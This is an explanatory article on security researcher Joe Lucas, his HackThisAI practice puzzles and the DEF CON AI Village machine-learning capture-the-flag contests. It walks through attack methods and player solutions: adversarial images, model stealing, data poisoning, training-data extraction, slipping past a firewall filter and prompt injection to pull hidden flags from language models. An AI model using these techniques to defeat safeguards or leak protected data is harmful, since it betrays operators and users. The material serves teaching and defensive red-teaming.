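# Joe Lucas's teaching on attacking machine learning at the DEF CON AI Village

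## Who Joe Lucas is and how his practice puzzles began

Joe (Joseph) Lucas is an American security researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, where he attacks machine learning systems to find their weaknesses. He also teaches other people how such attacks work. He wrote a set of practice puzzles called HackThisAI, and later, in August 2022, helped design and host a hacking competition for the AI Village, a community that meets at the DEF CON hacker conference. The puzzles are about adversarial machine learning, the study of how an attacker can make a machine learning system give wrong answers, spoil it during training or get private information out of it, and how its builders can prevent that.

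Lucas has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the United States Military Academy and a master's in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to NVIDIA's author page *Joseph Lucas*, he served in the Army at US Cyber Command and the 101st Airborne Division, and had worked as a data scientist by the time he left in 2020. He recalls in Shaikh, Kanali and Lucas's *Data Umbrella Interview* that he was first drawn to the field by adversarial images, which look right to a person but which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gets wrong. By 2022, according to PyData's speaker biography *Joseph Lucas* (2022), he had moved to NVIDIA from Amazon Web Services, where he was a technical programme manager on the red team.

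A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an outsider does. NVIDIA's AI Red Team combines security specialists and data scientists. Lucas introduced the team on NVIDIA's developer site in June 2023 with Will Pearce, who then worked at NVIDIA. They described an assessment that covers ordinary software flaws (such as an exposed web server), flaws peculiar to models (such as a classifier that a few altered pixels can fool), and the harm people could do with a model that works as its builders intended.

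Lucas's other security work is for open-source software. He sits on the security council of Jupyter, the project behind the notebooks many data scientists use, which combine runnable code with text and results. The Jupyter security group advises users and developers and coordinates the handling of reported flaws. He also founded and chairs the security committee of NumFOCUS, a body that supports more than 40 open-source projects. Linux Foundation's *Jupyter Workshops* (2026) lists a Jupyter security workshop in Berkeley on 31 March 2026. Afterwards, 2i2c's *Report from the Jupyter Security Working Group security tooling sprint* singled him out for thanks among the organisers.

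### DEF CON, the AI Village and capture-the-flag

DEF CON takes place in Las Vegas every summer and draws tens of thousands of hackers, according to DEF CON's 2024 almanack. Much of it happens in "villages", areas where people who share an interest (cars, satellites, social engineering) run their own talks and contests. Sven Cattell founded the AI Village in 2018, according to AI Village's *Leadership Team*. The AI Village describes its members as hackers and data scientists and wants to teach each group what the other knows.

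A capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, is a contest in which players solve security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a secret string of text called the flag, typically in a vulnerable program or website, according to Georgia Tech's *Digital Olympics*. Players submit the flags they find for points, with harder puzzles worth more, and the player with the most points at the end wins. Marking can be automatic because a player can get the flag only by solving the puzzle or stealing the answer. In a machine learning puzzle, a server might hold a model and release the flag only when a player sends an input that the model gets wrong in a particular way.

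Lucas did not bring this format to the village. In AI Village's 2018 *Opening Remarks*, the organisers announced a CTF of about 50 questions and said that nobody had held one on AI before. The village held another in 2019.

### The attacks, on a spam filter

In *AI Village CTF at DEF CON 27*, Dark Tangent invited players in the 2019 contest to "attack the spam filter". A spam filter is convenient for trying out the main attacks. Suppose a mail company trains a model on a large number of messages that people have marked as junk or wanted. The model gives each new message a score, and messages above a certain score go to the junk folder.

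*Evasion* means getting a wrong output from a trained model by changing the input, not the model. For example, a spammer swaps a few words in an advertisement, pads it with harmless sentences and tries again until it gets past the filter and reaches the inbox.

In *poisoning*, which happens earlier, the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the company trains its filter on users' "not junk" clicks, a spammer with a few thousand accounts can click that button on his own advertisements, and the next version of the filter will let them through.

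*Extraction* means querying a model to learn its structure or build a working copy. The spammer sends many messages, records the score each one gets, and trains his own model to reproduce those scores. He can then test new wordings on the copy in private, as often as he likes.

This has a counterpart in a commercial product. In March 2020 the US standards agency NIST published an entry, CVE-2019-20634, in the public catalogue of software flaws. According to the entry, anyone who collected the scores that the security firm Proofpoint wrote into email headers could build a "copy-cat" model and use it to craft malicious mail that scored well. Proofpoint replied in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that customers commonly run this scoring engine together with another scoring service. If so, a copy of the engine would help an attacker but would not reproduce the whole defence.

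*Inversion* means using a model's outputs or weights (the numbers it learned in training) to reconstruct what its training data looked like. An attacker starts with a meaningless message and makes small changes, keeping those that raise the filter's confidence that the message is genuine. The text may come to resemble the private mail that the company used for training, including its phrases and names.

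*Membership inference* is the narrower task of determining whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often give more confident scores to examples from their training data than to new ones. Someone with a copy of a sensitive email could compare its score with those of similar messages to guess whether the company had trained on it, and therefore whether the company had it.

*Prompt injection* only works on language models. If the company uses one to sort email, a spammer can add an instruction to file the message as urgent. The attack succeeds when the model follows that instruction instead of the developer's.

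All of these depend heavily on how much the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the filter's weights and can calculate which change to a message will lower its score most. A black-box attacker can only send messages and watch what happens to them.

In 2023, Pearce and Lucas named five of the six attacks as model vulnerabilities and treated prompt injection separately, as a problem that could span the model and the ordinary software around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard vocabulary for the field, makes a similar distinction. It separates predictive systems, such as the original spam filter, from generative ones, and lists prompt injection only for generative systems, under four aims: disrupting a service, corrupting its output, exposing private information and getting round limits on misuse. Its closest term to inversion is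 "reconstruction".

### HackThisAI

Some years before DEF CON 30 in 2022, Lucas took a workshop on adversarial machine learning. He enjoyed it but then found few ways to keep practising. People learning ordinary hacking have plenty of capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) to play, each with easy puzzles that lead to harder ones. Lucas decided to put machine learning attacks into the same form. He started with some of the easier puzzles, looked for collaborators, planned to pay for cloud hosting himself and submitted the idea to the DEF CON 30 call for challenges.

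In *HackThisAI* he sorts the puzzles by what the player has to do:

- Evade the model: fool it into the wrong output.
- Influence the model: change how it operates, through direct or indirect access to its training data or to the steps of its training.
- Steal the model: extract or invert it.
- Infer membership: find out whether a data point went into training.

By "steal", Lucas meant that players should send the model queries, work out its structure from the answers and rebuild it, rather than find and copy the file that contains it, as a conventional intruder would. He also warned that the categories overlap and that a complicated goal may take methods from several. In the Proofpoint case, for example, the attacker steals the model first in order to evade it afterwards.

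Evasion comes first on the list, and Lucas explains its importance by how programs use models. Few applications just display a model's answer. Most use it to decide what to do next. The mail company's software, for example, might quarantine a message when the score is above 0.9 and deliver it otherwise. An attacker who can choose the score can therefore choose, within limits, which part of the program runs next without changing its code. A great deal of conventional hacking also aims at this kind of control. How much an evasion matters depends on what the program does with the wrong label, which is a security flaw if it opens a door or approves a loan. Lucas adds that skill at evasion also helps with the puzzles on influencing and stealing models.

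Lucas wrote the puzzles for new data scientists, machine learning engineers and security professionals with a traditional background. Data scientists know how a classifier works but may never have thought about an attacker, and security professionals have the opposite problem. He meant the early puzzles to be approachable for all of these groups, and the later ones to require some invention and combinations of advanced techniques.

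Each puzzle is a single Jupyter notebook. Beginners can get stuck installing the right versions of machine learning software before they open the first puzzle, so Lucas put part of the collection on JupyterLite, a version of Jupyter that runs entirely in a web browser. He called the arrangement experimental and warned that it could be slow and buggy. He moved only puzzles with few or simple software requirements, among them *bad2good*, *baseball*, *credit_check* and *learning_to_fly*. Anyone who lost patience with the browser version could download the notebooks and run them at home. When a puzzle runs on the player's own machine, it is hard to keep its model or flag hidden from a determined player. This matters little for practice but a good deal in a contest with prizes, so a public competition would need servers.

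Lucas taught attacks for defensive reasons. Machine learning systems in everyday use were having unintended effects on society, and he thought that engineers who learned to think like hackers would understand the limits of their systems and build better controls for them. By contrast, the AI Village's stated mission is to get more people who already think like hackers to examine machine learning. NVIDIA shared Lucas's complaint about the lack of practice, writing in *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* that the field had "no clear onboarding and learning path" for people who wanted to test these systems.

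The argument is plausible, but Lucas offered no evidence for it, and his puzzles cover only the attacking half. All four categories put the player in the attacker's position, and none requires the player to repair the model afterwards, so players have to work out for themselves how to use their knowledge of an attack to build a control.

Lucas no longer maintains the collection. He says its format later shaped the village's 2022 and 2023 competitions, which reused some of the puzzles. He now refers visitors to Dreadnode, a company co-founded by Pearce that built the practice platform Crucible.

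### Lucas at the village

NVIDIA calls Lucas "one of the architects and hosts" of the 2022 competition, and PyData's biography says he worked with the AI Village to run it. The security training institute SANS gives Will Pearce much the same credit in his biography. Speakers and authors usually supply these biographies themselves, but nothing in the village's records contradicts them, and HackThisAI is independent evidence that Lucas was already designing this kind of puzzle before the competition. He was one of several designers. NVIDIA credits the challenges to village members from its own staff, AWS Security, Orang Labs and NetSec Explained.

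It is harder to establish whether he also taught from a stage there. On the Sunday of DEF CON 30, the competition's organisers held a results session where they went through the challenges and the players' solutions. AI Village's *DEFCON 30 Sunday Schedule* lists the speakers as "Will Pearce, and others!", and its overall programme lists only "CTF Authors" (AI Village, 2022). Lucas was one of those authors and may well have attended, but neither listing names him.

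Lucas's name is also missing from the 2019 to 2021 programmes (AI Village, 2021), although several workshops in the 2020 programme list no teacher. Pearce gave the hour-long workshop in 2021 on Counterfit, a tool for attacking models. He also opened the 2023 competition, in a fifteen-minute slot that AI Village's *DEFCON 31* lists under his name alone. The village's leadership page lists Pearce as CTF Lead and does not include Lucas.

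The later programmes vary in how well they show whether Lucas took part. AI Village (2024) gives a title but no speaker for most sessions, so his absence from that schedule means little. The AI Village page for 2025 announces deepfake karaoke and a hackathon on AI evaluations but lists no talks, although HackerOne's *DEF CON 33* describes one at the village by Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee. The 2026 programme is much better evidence because it lists the speakers for the stage talks and fireside chats and the presenters of 34 posters, and Lucas is not among them. The AI Village managed to record only one of that year's fireside chats, with the security writer Bruce Schneier, so recordings add no evidence about the others.

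PyData, by contrast, listed Lucas as a speaker in 2022. His talk, intended for data scientists and IT staff, was about what a hacker can do after getting into a computer that runs Jupyter. He planned to explain why such machines are valuable targets, demonstrate several attacks and finish with defences.

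## The 2022 competition and the attacks it taught

The AI Village and NVIDIA's AI Red Team held the month-long DEF CON 30 competition on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best model for a dataset. NVIDIA counted 22 challenges and more than 3,000 competitors from over 70 countries, some new to Kaggle and others Grandmasters, its top rank. Kaggle put up $25,000 in prizes. Lucas was one of the challenge writers, who came from four organisations, but NVIDIA does not say who wrote which challenge. Two challenges, "Bad to Good" and "Baseball", have the same titles as challenges in Lucas's *HackThisAI*, so he probably contributed those two.

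The organisers chose Kaggle partly for its users. Hackers already knew the capture-the-flag format, but the village also wanted machine learning engineers, and Kaggle had many who were curious about security. The site also supplied computing power, data hosting, documentation and scoring, so the village had to build very little itself. The competition still needed challenge servers, which are no longer running.

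Competitor Almamon Rasool Abdali described 19 of the 22 puzzles, worth between 100 and 800 points each, in *D3FC0N30 CTF Writeup*. He played in short sessions after midnight and solved every puzzle except Sloth, Inference and Crop2. At the end of the writeup, he thanks "Will and Lucas", presumably Will Pearce and Joe Lucas.

### Clusters and dimensions

Four of the puzzles, all called Math, contain no attack. In the first, players counted the clusters (groups of points lying close together) in each of three data files, and the three counts in a row made the flag. Abdali used the elbow method, in which a program sorts the points into two clusters, then three, then four, and each time measures how far the points lie from the centre of their cluster. The distance shrinks with every extra cluster, but much more slowly after the true number, so a graph of the distance bends at that number. NVIDIA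 also mentions the silhouette score, which compares how close a point is to its own cluster with how close it is to the next one.

The second and third puzzles were about dimensionality. A table might have 100 columns, but if its points all lie on a flat sheet, the data are really two-dimensional, because two numbers are enough to locate any point. Abdali warns that a player who prints the shape of the table gets the wrong answer. One remedy is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points spread out most, so that the player can count the ones that matter. The fourth puzzle combined dimensionality with clustering. Players had to find the dimensionality of each cluster and list the results from the smallest cluster to the largest.

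Abdali thought the organisers wanted to give everyone the same foundation before the harder tasks. Some of those tasks used it directly. In Wifi, each character of a password was a point in a space with many dimensions. Abdali reduced the dimensions, started from the opening characters that all flags shared, and followed neighbouring points until he reached the closing bracket. In Baseball, a team's software identified pitchers by where they threw, and players had to position 15 pitches so that the software would attribute them to a pitcher called Henry. Abdali put most in Henry's usual area and added a few stray ones to make the pattern look natural.

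Don't Free the Murderbots, another puzzle without an attack, taught players to consider the consequences of errors. They had environmental readings from a row of locked cells and had to release at least ten humans and no robots. A classifier that was right most of the time was not accurate enough to rely on for every cell, but players did not have to free every human, so they could open only the cells it rated most likely to hold humans.

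### Fooling an image classifier

In Hotdog, the introductory evasion puzzle, a dog called Chester wanted a classifier to label him a hot dog. Abdali uploaded a photograph of a real hot dog and got the flag, because the server did not check what he had sent. The organisers prevented this in Hotterdog, worth 400 points. Players had to alter Chester's photograph so that the classifier labelled it a hot dog while a person would still see Chester.

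Abdali solved it with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. During training, a program adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

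Here x is the original picture, x' is the altered one, and L is the loss for the correct label. The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, and ε is the amount each pixel value changes.

This pushes the picture away from the correct label without controlling where it ends up, and Chester might turn into a sofa. Hotterdog required one particular wrong answer. For that there is a targeted form, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give as:

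x' = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL_target)

The loss now measures how far the model is from answering "hot dog", and the minus sign makes it smaller.

An invented example shows why changes too small to notice can be enough. Suppose a very simple model takes a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts s into a probability of "hot dog" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Chester's photograph scores −3, a probability of about 5%. The weights have an average size of 0.05, ignoring their signs. The attacker sets ε to 0.01, brightening every pixel with a positive weight by that amount and darkening every pixel with a negative one. Every change raises the score, by a total of 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. The score is now +2, a probability of about 88%, although no pixel has changed by more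 than a hundredth of its range.

Random changes of the same size would have barely moved the score, because about half would have raised it and half would have lowered it. If all the weights were equally large, the typical net shift would have been only 0.05.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this simple model. The shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same. For a model like the invented one, the method produces the most damaging change possible within the limit. They tried it on a model of this type that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25, which makes a visible change but leaves the digits readable to people.

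The method is only an approximation for a neural network, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Kurakin and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a single step made a network misclassify 63% to 69% of the images. They then took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. When they aimed these steps at the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, it misclassified more than 99% of the images.

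Players could solve some puzzles without gradients. In Honor Student, they had to alter an F on a report card so that a classifier read it as an A, and Abdali blended a picture of an A into the F. DeepFake was worth the most points of the 19 puzzles he described. Players had to get a doctored video past a detector, and Abdali did it by cutting the frames with a swapped face and freezing the clean ones.

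### Attacks on a copy

The gradient method requires the model's weights, which a remote service does not normally give out. NVIDIA praised how one player, John MacGillivray, got round this in Hotterdog. He worked out that the classifier was a version of MobileNet, a published family of small image-recognition networks, and could then prepare his attack offline.

The Theft challenge was built entirely around this approach. A client's website identified images, and players had to steal its model and use what they learned to make a photograph of an owl pass for a loggerhead turtle. In the textbook version, the attacker trains a substitute model on the site's answers, as the spammer did with the filter's scores. Because he has the substitute's weights, he can calculate gradients and use them to alter the photograph until the substitute classifies it as a turtle. He then sends the altered photograph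 to the real site.

The attacker does not need labelled images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the researchers made up their own inputs and used the target's outputs as labels. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tried the method on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained a substitute for each with 800 queries, then used the substitutes to alter inputs. The Amazon-hosted classifier misclassified 96% of the altered inputs, and the Google-hosted one misclassified 89%.

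Theft was harder than those figures suggest, because Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, while a player needed the model to answer "turtle". According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), images made to produce one chosen label carry over to other models less often. In an earlier attack on the image service Clarifai, only 18% did. The type of model matters too. In tests on handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues found that a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38% of the altered images, depending on the type of model used to make them, and a decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89%. Kurakin and colleagues also found that images made in many small steps transfer somewhat less well than those made in a single step, although they most reliably fool the model they were made on. Still, the organisers gave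 Theft only 100 points, as many as the first Math puzzle, and linked to a solution from an older contest to get players started.

As a defence, the server in Salt altered each image before classifying it. Players had to change a picture of a turtle so that the server would classify it as a great grey owl despite those alterations. Abdali reused his code from Theft and added noise similar to the server's while he worked out the changes to the picture.

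Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain why this kind of defence is weak. Random alterations make any single gradient unreliable, because it is right for one draw of the noise and wrong for the next. The attacker therefore makes many noisy versions of the picture, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average. If t is a random alteration and f the classifier's output, the reasoning takes one line:

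∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

E means the average over the possible alterations, so the average gradient points towards a picture that works against the noise in general. The attacker has to know what kind of noise the defender uses but not the particular draw. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a free library of attacks and defences, describes a ready-made component for this averaging, so players in 2022 did not have to write it themselves.

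The lesson of Salt applies to serious defences too. Athalye and two colleagues examined nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients useless, through randomness or by other means. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

A 500-point puzzle applied the same idea to conventional security. A web application firewall, a filter that blocks harmful requests to a website, used a model trained to recognise attempts to exploit one undisclosed flaw. Players had to identify the flaw from what the firewall blocked, then reword a malicious request so that it got through. The organisers told them that the model judged text in blocks of five characters. Abdali recognised the sample input as an encoded command, searched for it in a public database of exploits and guessed that the flaw was a famous old one. A small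 change to the usual attack got past the filter.

### Poisoned data

In Bad to Good, a school classifier sorts students into good and bad, and a student called Henry has access to the records of one of four classes. Players edited and submitted the file for that class, and had to get Henry classified as good without making the tampering obvious. Players could alter his classmates' records as well as his own, and a classifier learns its rule from everyone's. For example, if the file shows several good students with many demerits, a model trained on it will learn to count demerits less heavily against Henry. Abdali first checked which columns went with a high score. Demerits lowered the score and absences had a smaller effect, so he adjusted those two columns and rescaled them until he got the result he wanted.

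Token, a subtler challenge worth 500 points, used a sentiment model, which sorts text into positive and negative. The model had learned to treat the word SECRETKEY as very negative. Players had to make it rate the word positive with over 80% confidence, and they could delete only two rows from a data file to do so.

This is possible because the model receives numbers instead of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, reads the data file and gives each word a number. The puzzle's instructions mention rebuilding only the tokenizer, so the model's weights presumably stayed the same. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that SECRETKEY is word 50 and the model has learned that 50 is bad and 49 is good. If the deletion removes an earlier word from the list, SECRETKEY moves up to 49 and the model treats it as good. Abdali found his two rows by looking at the most common tokens in the file. This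 poisoning is unusual because an attacker can reverse the model's verdict by changing a file that the tokenizer reads, without touching the model or the rows about SECRETKEY.

### Getting the training data back out

In Inference, players could only send images to a classifier and read its answers. Some of its training images showed the characters of the flag, which players had to identify. NVIDIA describes three ways they did this. Some kept generating images by randomly shuffling pixel values. Others guessed that the training data might include a standard collection and sent in images from EMNIST, a public set of handwritten letters and digits. A third group used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The flag was D3FC0N, a hacker's spelling of the conference's name that also appeared in several places on its website, so a player who had found a few characters could have guessed the rest.

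NVIDIA calls this membership inference, but one of its favourite solutions, by a player called Fournierp, uses model inversion. NIST (2025) lists the two separately among privacy attacks. Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data, while inversion has to produce a record. In this puzzle, inversion is the targeted attack from Hotterdog, starting from a blank image and aiming for a character such as D. The attack needs gradients, which a player without the model's weights can estimate by sending many slightly different images and comparing the outputs. The toolbox can also do this.

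The EMNIST route looks most like membership inference, because the player starts with real candidates. But a high score for a handwritten D shows only that the classifier has learned that shape, not that this particular image was in the training set. The player didn't need to prove that it was, since a recognisable D was enough to read the flag. Inference was therefore better practice for inversion than for membership inference, the attack NVIDIA named.

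Another puzzle, "Excuse Me, Your Training Data Is Leaking", involved a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. Its makers had trained it on Russian novels and, by accident, on system files that included an unencrypted password list. The files were gone, but players had the model's weights and one user's login name. They gave the model the text leading up to the password, added the character it predicted as most likely to come next, and repeated this until they had the whole password. The model had memorised the password, so players could recover it exactly, whereas inverting an image classifier usually yields something that resembles the training data.

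### Crop2

Nobody solved Crop2 during the competition. Players received a poisoned image-cropping model and one example of its training data. They had to recreate the poisoned sample that had corrupted the model, to within a set margin of error. No standard method exists for this, and NVIDIA put the number of possible combinations of pixels and colours at over 800 billion. For the last two weeks, the players' forums were full of theories, and the organisers checked the leaderboard every hour in case somebody had solved the challenge.

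The day after the competition ended, the organisers released hints. An important one was that the colours probably came from the default palettes of matplotlib, a program data scientists commonly use to draw charts. That cut the search to hundreds of thousands of options, and a competitor found the answer within a few hours. He had been working with 16 million colours, and said a hint "helped me realize that we only needed to use nine colors".

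The count of 800 billion assumed that every colour was equally likely, but a person had made the sample, probably with ordinary tools at their default settings. An attacker who considers how the defender works can rule out nearly all the possibilities before searching. The players who tried EMNIST on Inference and the one who recognised MobileNet in Hotterdog had made the same kind of guess. In Crop2, though, nobody found the right guess without help during the month of competition. The village had met this problem before. According to Stratosphere IPS's *Creating "Too much noise" in DEFCON AI village CTF challenge*, nobody solved the "Too much noise" puzzle at the 2018 contest either, and its author later published an explanation of how to approach it.

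## Language models join the puzzles, and NVIDIA teaches a course

The AI Village's next competition, for DEF CON 31, ran on Kaggle in the autumn of 2023 and had 27 challenges. Repossi (2023), in *Kaggle DEFCON31*, reports finishing 75th out of 1,345 in the ranking. NVIDIA's figure of more than 3,000 "competitors" for 2022 may include people who joined but never found a flag, so it is unclear from these figures whether interest fell.

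According to CLIST's *Standings AI Village Capture the Flag @ DEFCON31* (2023), the entry in 9th place had 24 flags, the one in 294th had 14 and the one in 447th had nine, so about two thirds of the field finished with nine or fewer. One of the 27 challenges was a test that gave out its flag for any input.

Lucas probably helped to build this competition too, though the evidence is weaker than for 2022. In *HackThisAI* he takes credit only for the format, and his NVIDIA biography does not mention the 2023 event. But the player who finished eleventh thanked four people by their Kaggle user names for putting the competition together, and one was "lucasjt", which fits Joseph T. Lucas. It is unknown which puzzles he wrote, if any.

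### Evasion by trial and error

In a puzzle called Granny, players had to alter a photograph of a wolf so that a classifier labelled it a Granny Smith apple. The server returned the model's probability for each label but not its weights, so players could not use the gradient method directly.

They could still make progress by trial and error. A player changes the picture slightly, sends it to the server and looks at the score for "apple". If the score has gone up, the player keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it and tries another. Programmers call this hill climbing. An invented run might start like this:

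| Query | Change | Score for "apple" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2% | Starting point |
| 2 | Tint the wolf's back slightly green | 3% | Keep |
| 3 | Darken the snow | 2% | Undo |
| 4 | Brighten the snow | 5% | Keep |
| 5 | Blur the ears | 4% | Undo |
| 6 | Tint the chest slightly green | 9% | Keep |

Six queries have raised the score from 2% to 9%, and the player still knows nothing about the weights. The failed third query was useful because it showed that darkening the snow lowers the score, so brightening it is a good thing to try next. In practice a program makes the changes, usually to small groups of pixels, and repeats the loop thousands of times.

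Hill climbing can get stuck. Suppose the wolf picture scores 9%. Rounding its outline lowers the score to 8% and drawing a stalk lowers it to 7%, but doing both raises it to 20%. The program rejects each change on its own and never tries them together. A genetic algorithm is less prone to this. It keeps many altered pictures at once, discards those with the lowest scores and makes new ones by combining parts of the rest, so it may keep a picture with a rounded outline long enough to add a stalk. conor-99, in *AI Village CTF*, used a genetic algorithm on the first two of Granny's three levels and finished the competition in sixth place.

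The main difficulty is the number of queries. The classifier, MobileNetV2, takes a colour picture 224 pixels square, which contains about 150,000 brightness values. Measuring the effect of each value separately would take about 150,000 queries, whereas someone with the weights can get all the effects from a single gradient calculation. In *defcon31 kaggle ctf challenge* (2023), a player with 19 flags describes starting from a picture of the target and gradually moving it towards the wolf. This was very slow, and the player never solved Granny.

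That player had first tried and failed to find a local model that matched the server's. ir2718, in *defcon-ai-ctf-2023*, found one by trying several published versions of MobileNetV2, which the puzzle's text mentioned, until one gave probabilities within about 0.0001 of the server's. ir2718 then solved Granny with an ordinary white-box attack, using a series of small gradient steps. The puzzle could teach different skills depending on whether the player identified the model.

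In *AI CTF Solutions*, Mulla labels the second level an attack under JPEG compression and the third a single-pixel attack. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include some of an attacker's changes, but ir2718's method still worked with some adjustments to its settings. Neither ir2718 nor conor-99 solved the third level. Another player decided it was probably impossible because the server shrank the picture to a third of its width before classifying it, so too little of any one-pixel change remained.

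Passphrase applied the same loop to text. A sentiment model scored each phrase as negative, neutral and positive, and players looked for a new phrase with the same three scores as a given one. Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. It is simpler to swap whole words and keep the swaps that bring the scores closer to the target. If the target is 97% positive, for example, a swap that raises the phrase from 90% to 94% is worth keeping. conor-99 did this on a local model, which could be queried without limit, using only English words of the same length as the originals.

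Several other puzzles also took this kind of patience. In the first Cluster puzzle, players had to find a group of people whom a model wrongly predicted to have high incomes. ir2718 noticed that people in technical support gave a promising score, then removed them from the list one at a time and watched how the score changed. For Inversion, a successor to the 2022 puzzle about reading a flag out of a classifier, ir2718 sent black images with a single white pixel in different positions and plotted the returned probabilities. The plots showed rough shapes of the letters, and ir2718 guessed the rest.

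### Models that guard a secret

In eight of the 2023 puzzles, players had to get a flag out of a language model. Six of these made up a series called What is the Flag, and the other two were Spanglish and Pirate Flag. In two more puzzles, both called What's My IP?, players had to persuade a model to write a record that would redirect somebody's email.

The secret-guarding puzzles are simple to build. The application places hidden text before the player's message, containing the flag and typically an instruction not to reveal it. The model receives both as one continuous text and writes a reply.

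Another 2023 puzzle, Pixelated, helps to explain why this arrangement is weak. Its server read the words in an uploaded picture and pasted them into a request written in XML, a format that marks the start and end of each field with tags. One field stated that the sender was not an administrator. Players uploaded pictures of text containing tags that closed the text field early and added a field granting them administrator rights. A developer can prevent this attack completely by making the server treat everything in the picture as plain characters.

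Databases have a similar remedy for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a database can take the command and the user's input separately, so that it never runs the input as a command. A language model can't separate them this way, because it predicts each token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the player's message. Training makes the model likely to follow the developer, but no part of the software enforces this.

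Developers can label each part of the text as an instruction or as untrusted material. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends such labels but finds that they do not create a hard boundary, because they are more text for the model to interpret. Developers can also block known attack phrases, but an attacker can always reword the request. Players in 2023 did this by asking for the secret in an altered form or by giving the model another task whose answer would include it.

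*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal numbers and do not enforce a separation between them. The proof has three parts: the model cannot reliably work out from those numbers who wrote a piece of text, untrusted text enters the calculations that determine what the model does next, and finite training cannot cover the infinite ways to express the same attack. The result does not mean that every attack works or that developers cannot make attacks rarer, and it does not apply to a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.

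In the puzzles, then, the developer's mistake was to put the flag in the hidden text at all. At a conference a year later, Rich Harang, a security architect at NVIDIA, warned more generally that if a model has access to some data, somebody can get the model to output it (NVIDIA, 2024).

### What a player learns by guessing

conor-99 solved 24 of the 27 challenges and published a one-line method for each. For 11 of them the method is "Manual guessing". These were the eight puzzles with a guarded flag, the two about redirecting email, and Semantle, a word game in which the server scores how close a guess is in meaning to a hidden word.

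Easy puzzles like this are worth including because they let a player with no tools or mathematics see, within a few minutes, a model reveal something its developer told it to protect. The AI Village took a similar approach at DEF CON 31 with Prompt Detective, a workshop for beginners. According to the AI Village, participants would practise prompt injection on several models that had received different amounts of training from human feedback, so they could compare how well the models resisted.

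It is less clear what the player can do afterwards. Someone who gets the flag on the ninth attempt may not know why that attempt worked, or whether it would work again on the same model or on another. The 19-flag player in *defcon31 kaggle ctf challenge* solved all six What is the Flag puzzles quickly by experimenting and searching the web for techniques, and thought luck had played a part in the competition as a whole. But the same player learned in detail from another puzzle, Pickle, how files in a certain format can run an attacker's code when a program opens them.

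Guessing by hand resembles hill climbing in that the player tries a message, reads the reply and adjusts. But Granny's server returned a number, so a program could tell whether each change had helped, whereas with a language model the player has to judge which of two polite refusals was closer to success. In Semantle, the approach depended on the player. conor-99 guessed by hand, the 19-flag player wrote a program that found related words and climbed towards the answer, and ir2718 started by submitting 5,000 common English words. All three got the flag, but only the last two practised a method they could reuse elsewhere, though conor-99 may have worked more systematically than the brief label "manual guessing" suggests.

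*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a contest at an academic conference in which teams first built defences to stop a model revealing a secret and then attacked one another's. Attackers got past every defence at least once. Teams therefore had the experience of writing a careful defence and seeing it fail, which players in 2023 did not get because they only attacked a model that somebody else had set up.

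### The course at Black Hat

In August 2023 NVIDIA taught a two-day course on attacking machine learning at Black Hat USA. Black Hat is a separate conference from DEF CON, although both take place in Las Vegas in the same week or so. NVIDIA says the course had more than 20 Jupyter notebooks and 200 slides, in this order:

1. Introduction
2. Evasion
3. Extraction
4. Assessments
5. Inversion
6. Membership inference
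7. Poisoning
8. All of the above, applied to large language models

Each module began with some theory and went on to applied scenarios. Students started with the basics of NumPy, a library for calculating with tables of numbers, and ended with automated attacks on language models, when they already knew the older attacks. This order suits beginners. Evasion was the first attack taught, as in Lucas's HackThisAI, and extraction came next, so students learned how to copy a model just after learning what an attacker can do with a copy. The instructors admitted that "it was a lot", and students took the slides and notebooks home.

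In the assessments module, the instructors gave students a basic method for examining a company's own systems, based on the framework that NVIDIA's AI Red Team uses. The competition puzzles have no equivalent. Students asked many questions about how likely attacks on machine learning are and how much damage they do. A puzzle does not address those questions, because its designer has already decided that the attack is possible and worth points. The instructors replied that attackers get past machine learning in security products every day. They wanted students to understand the attacks well enough to choose defences that suited their own organisations.

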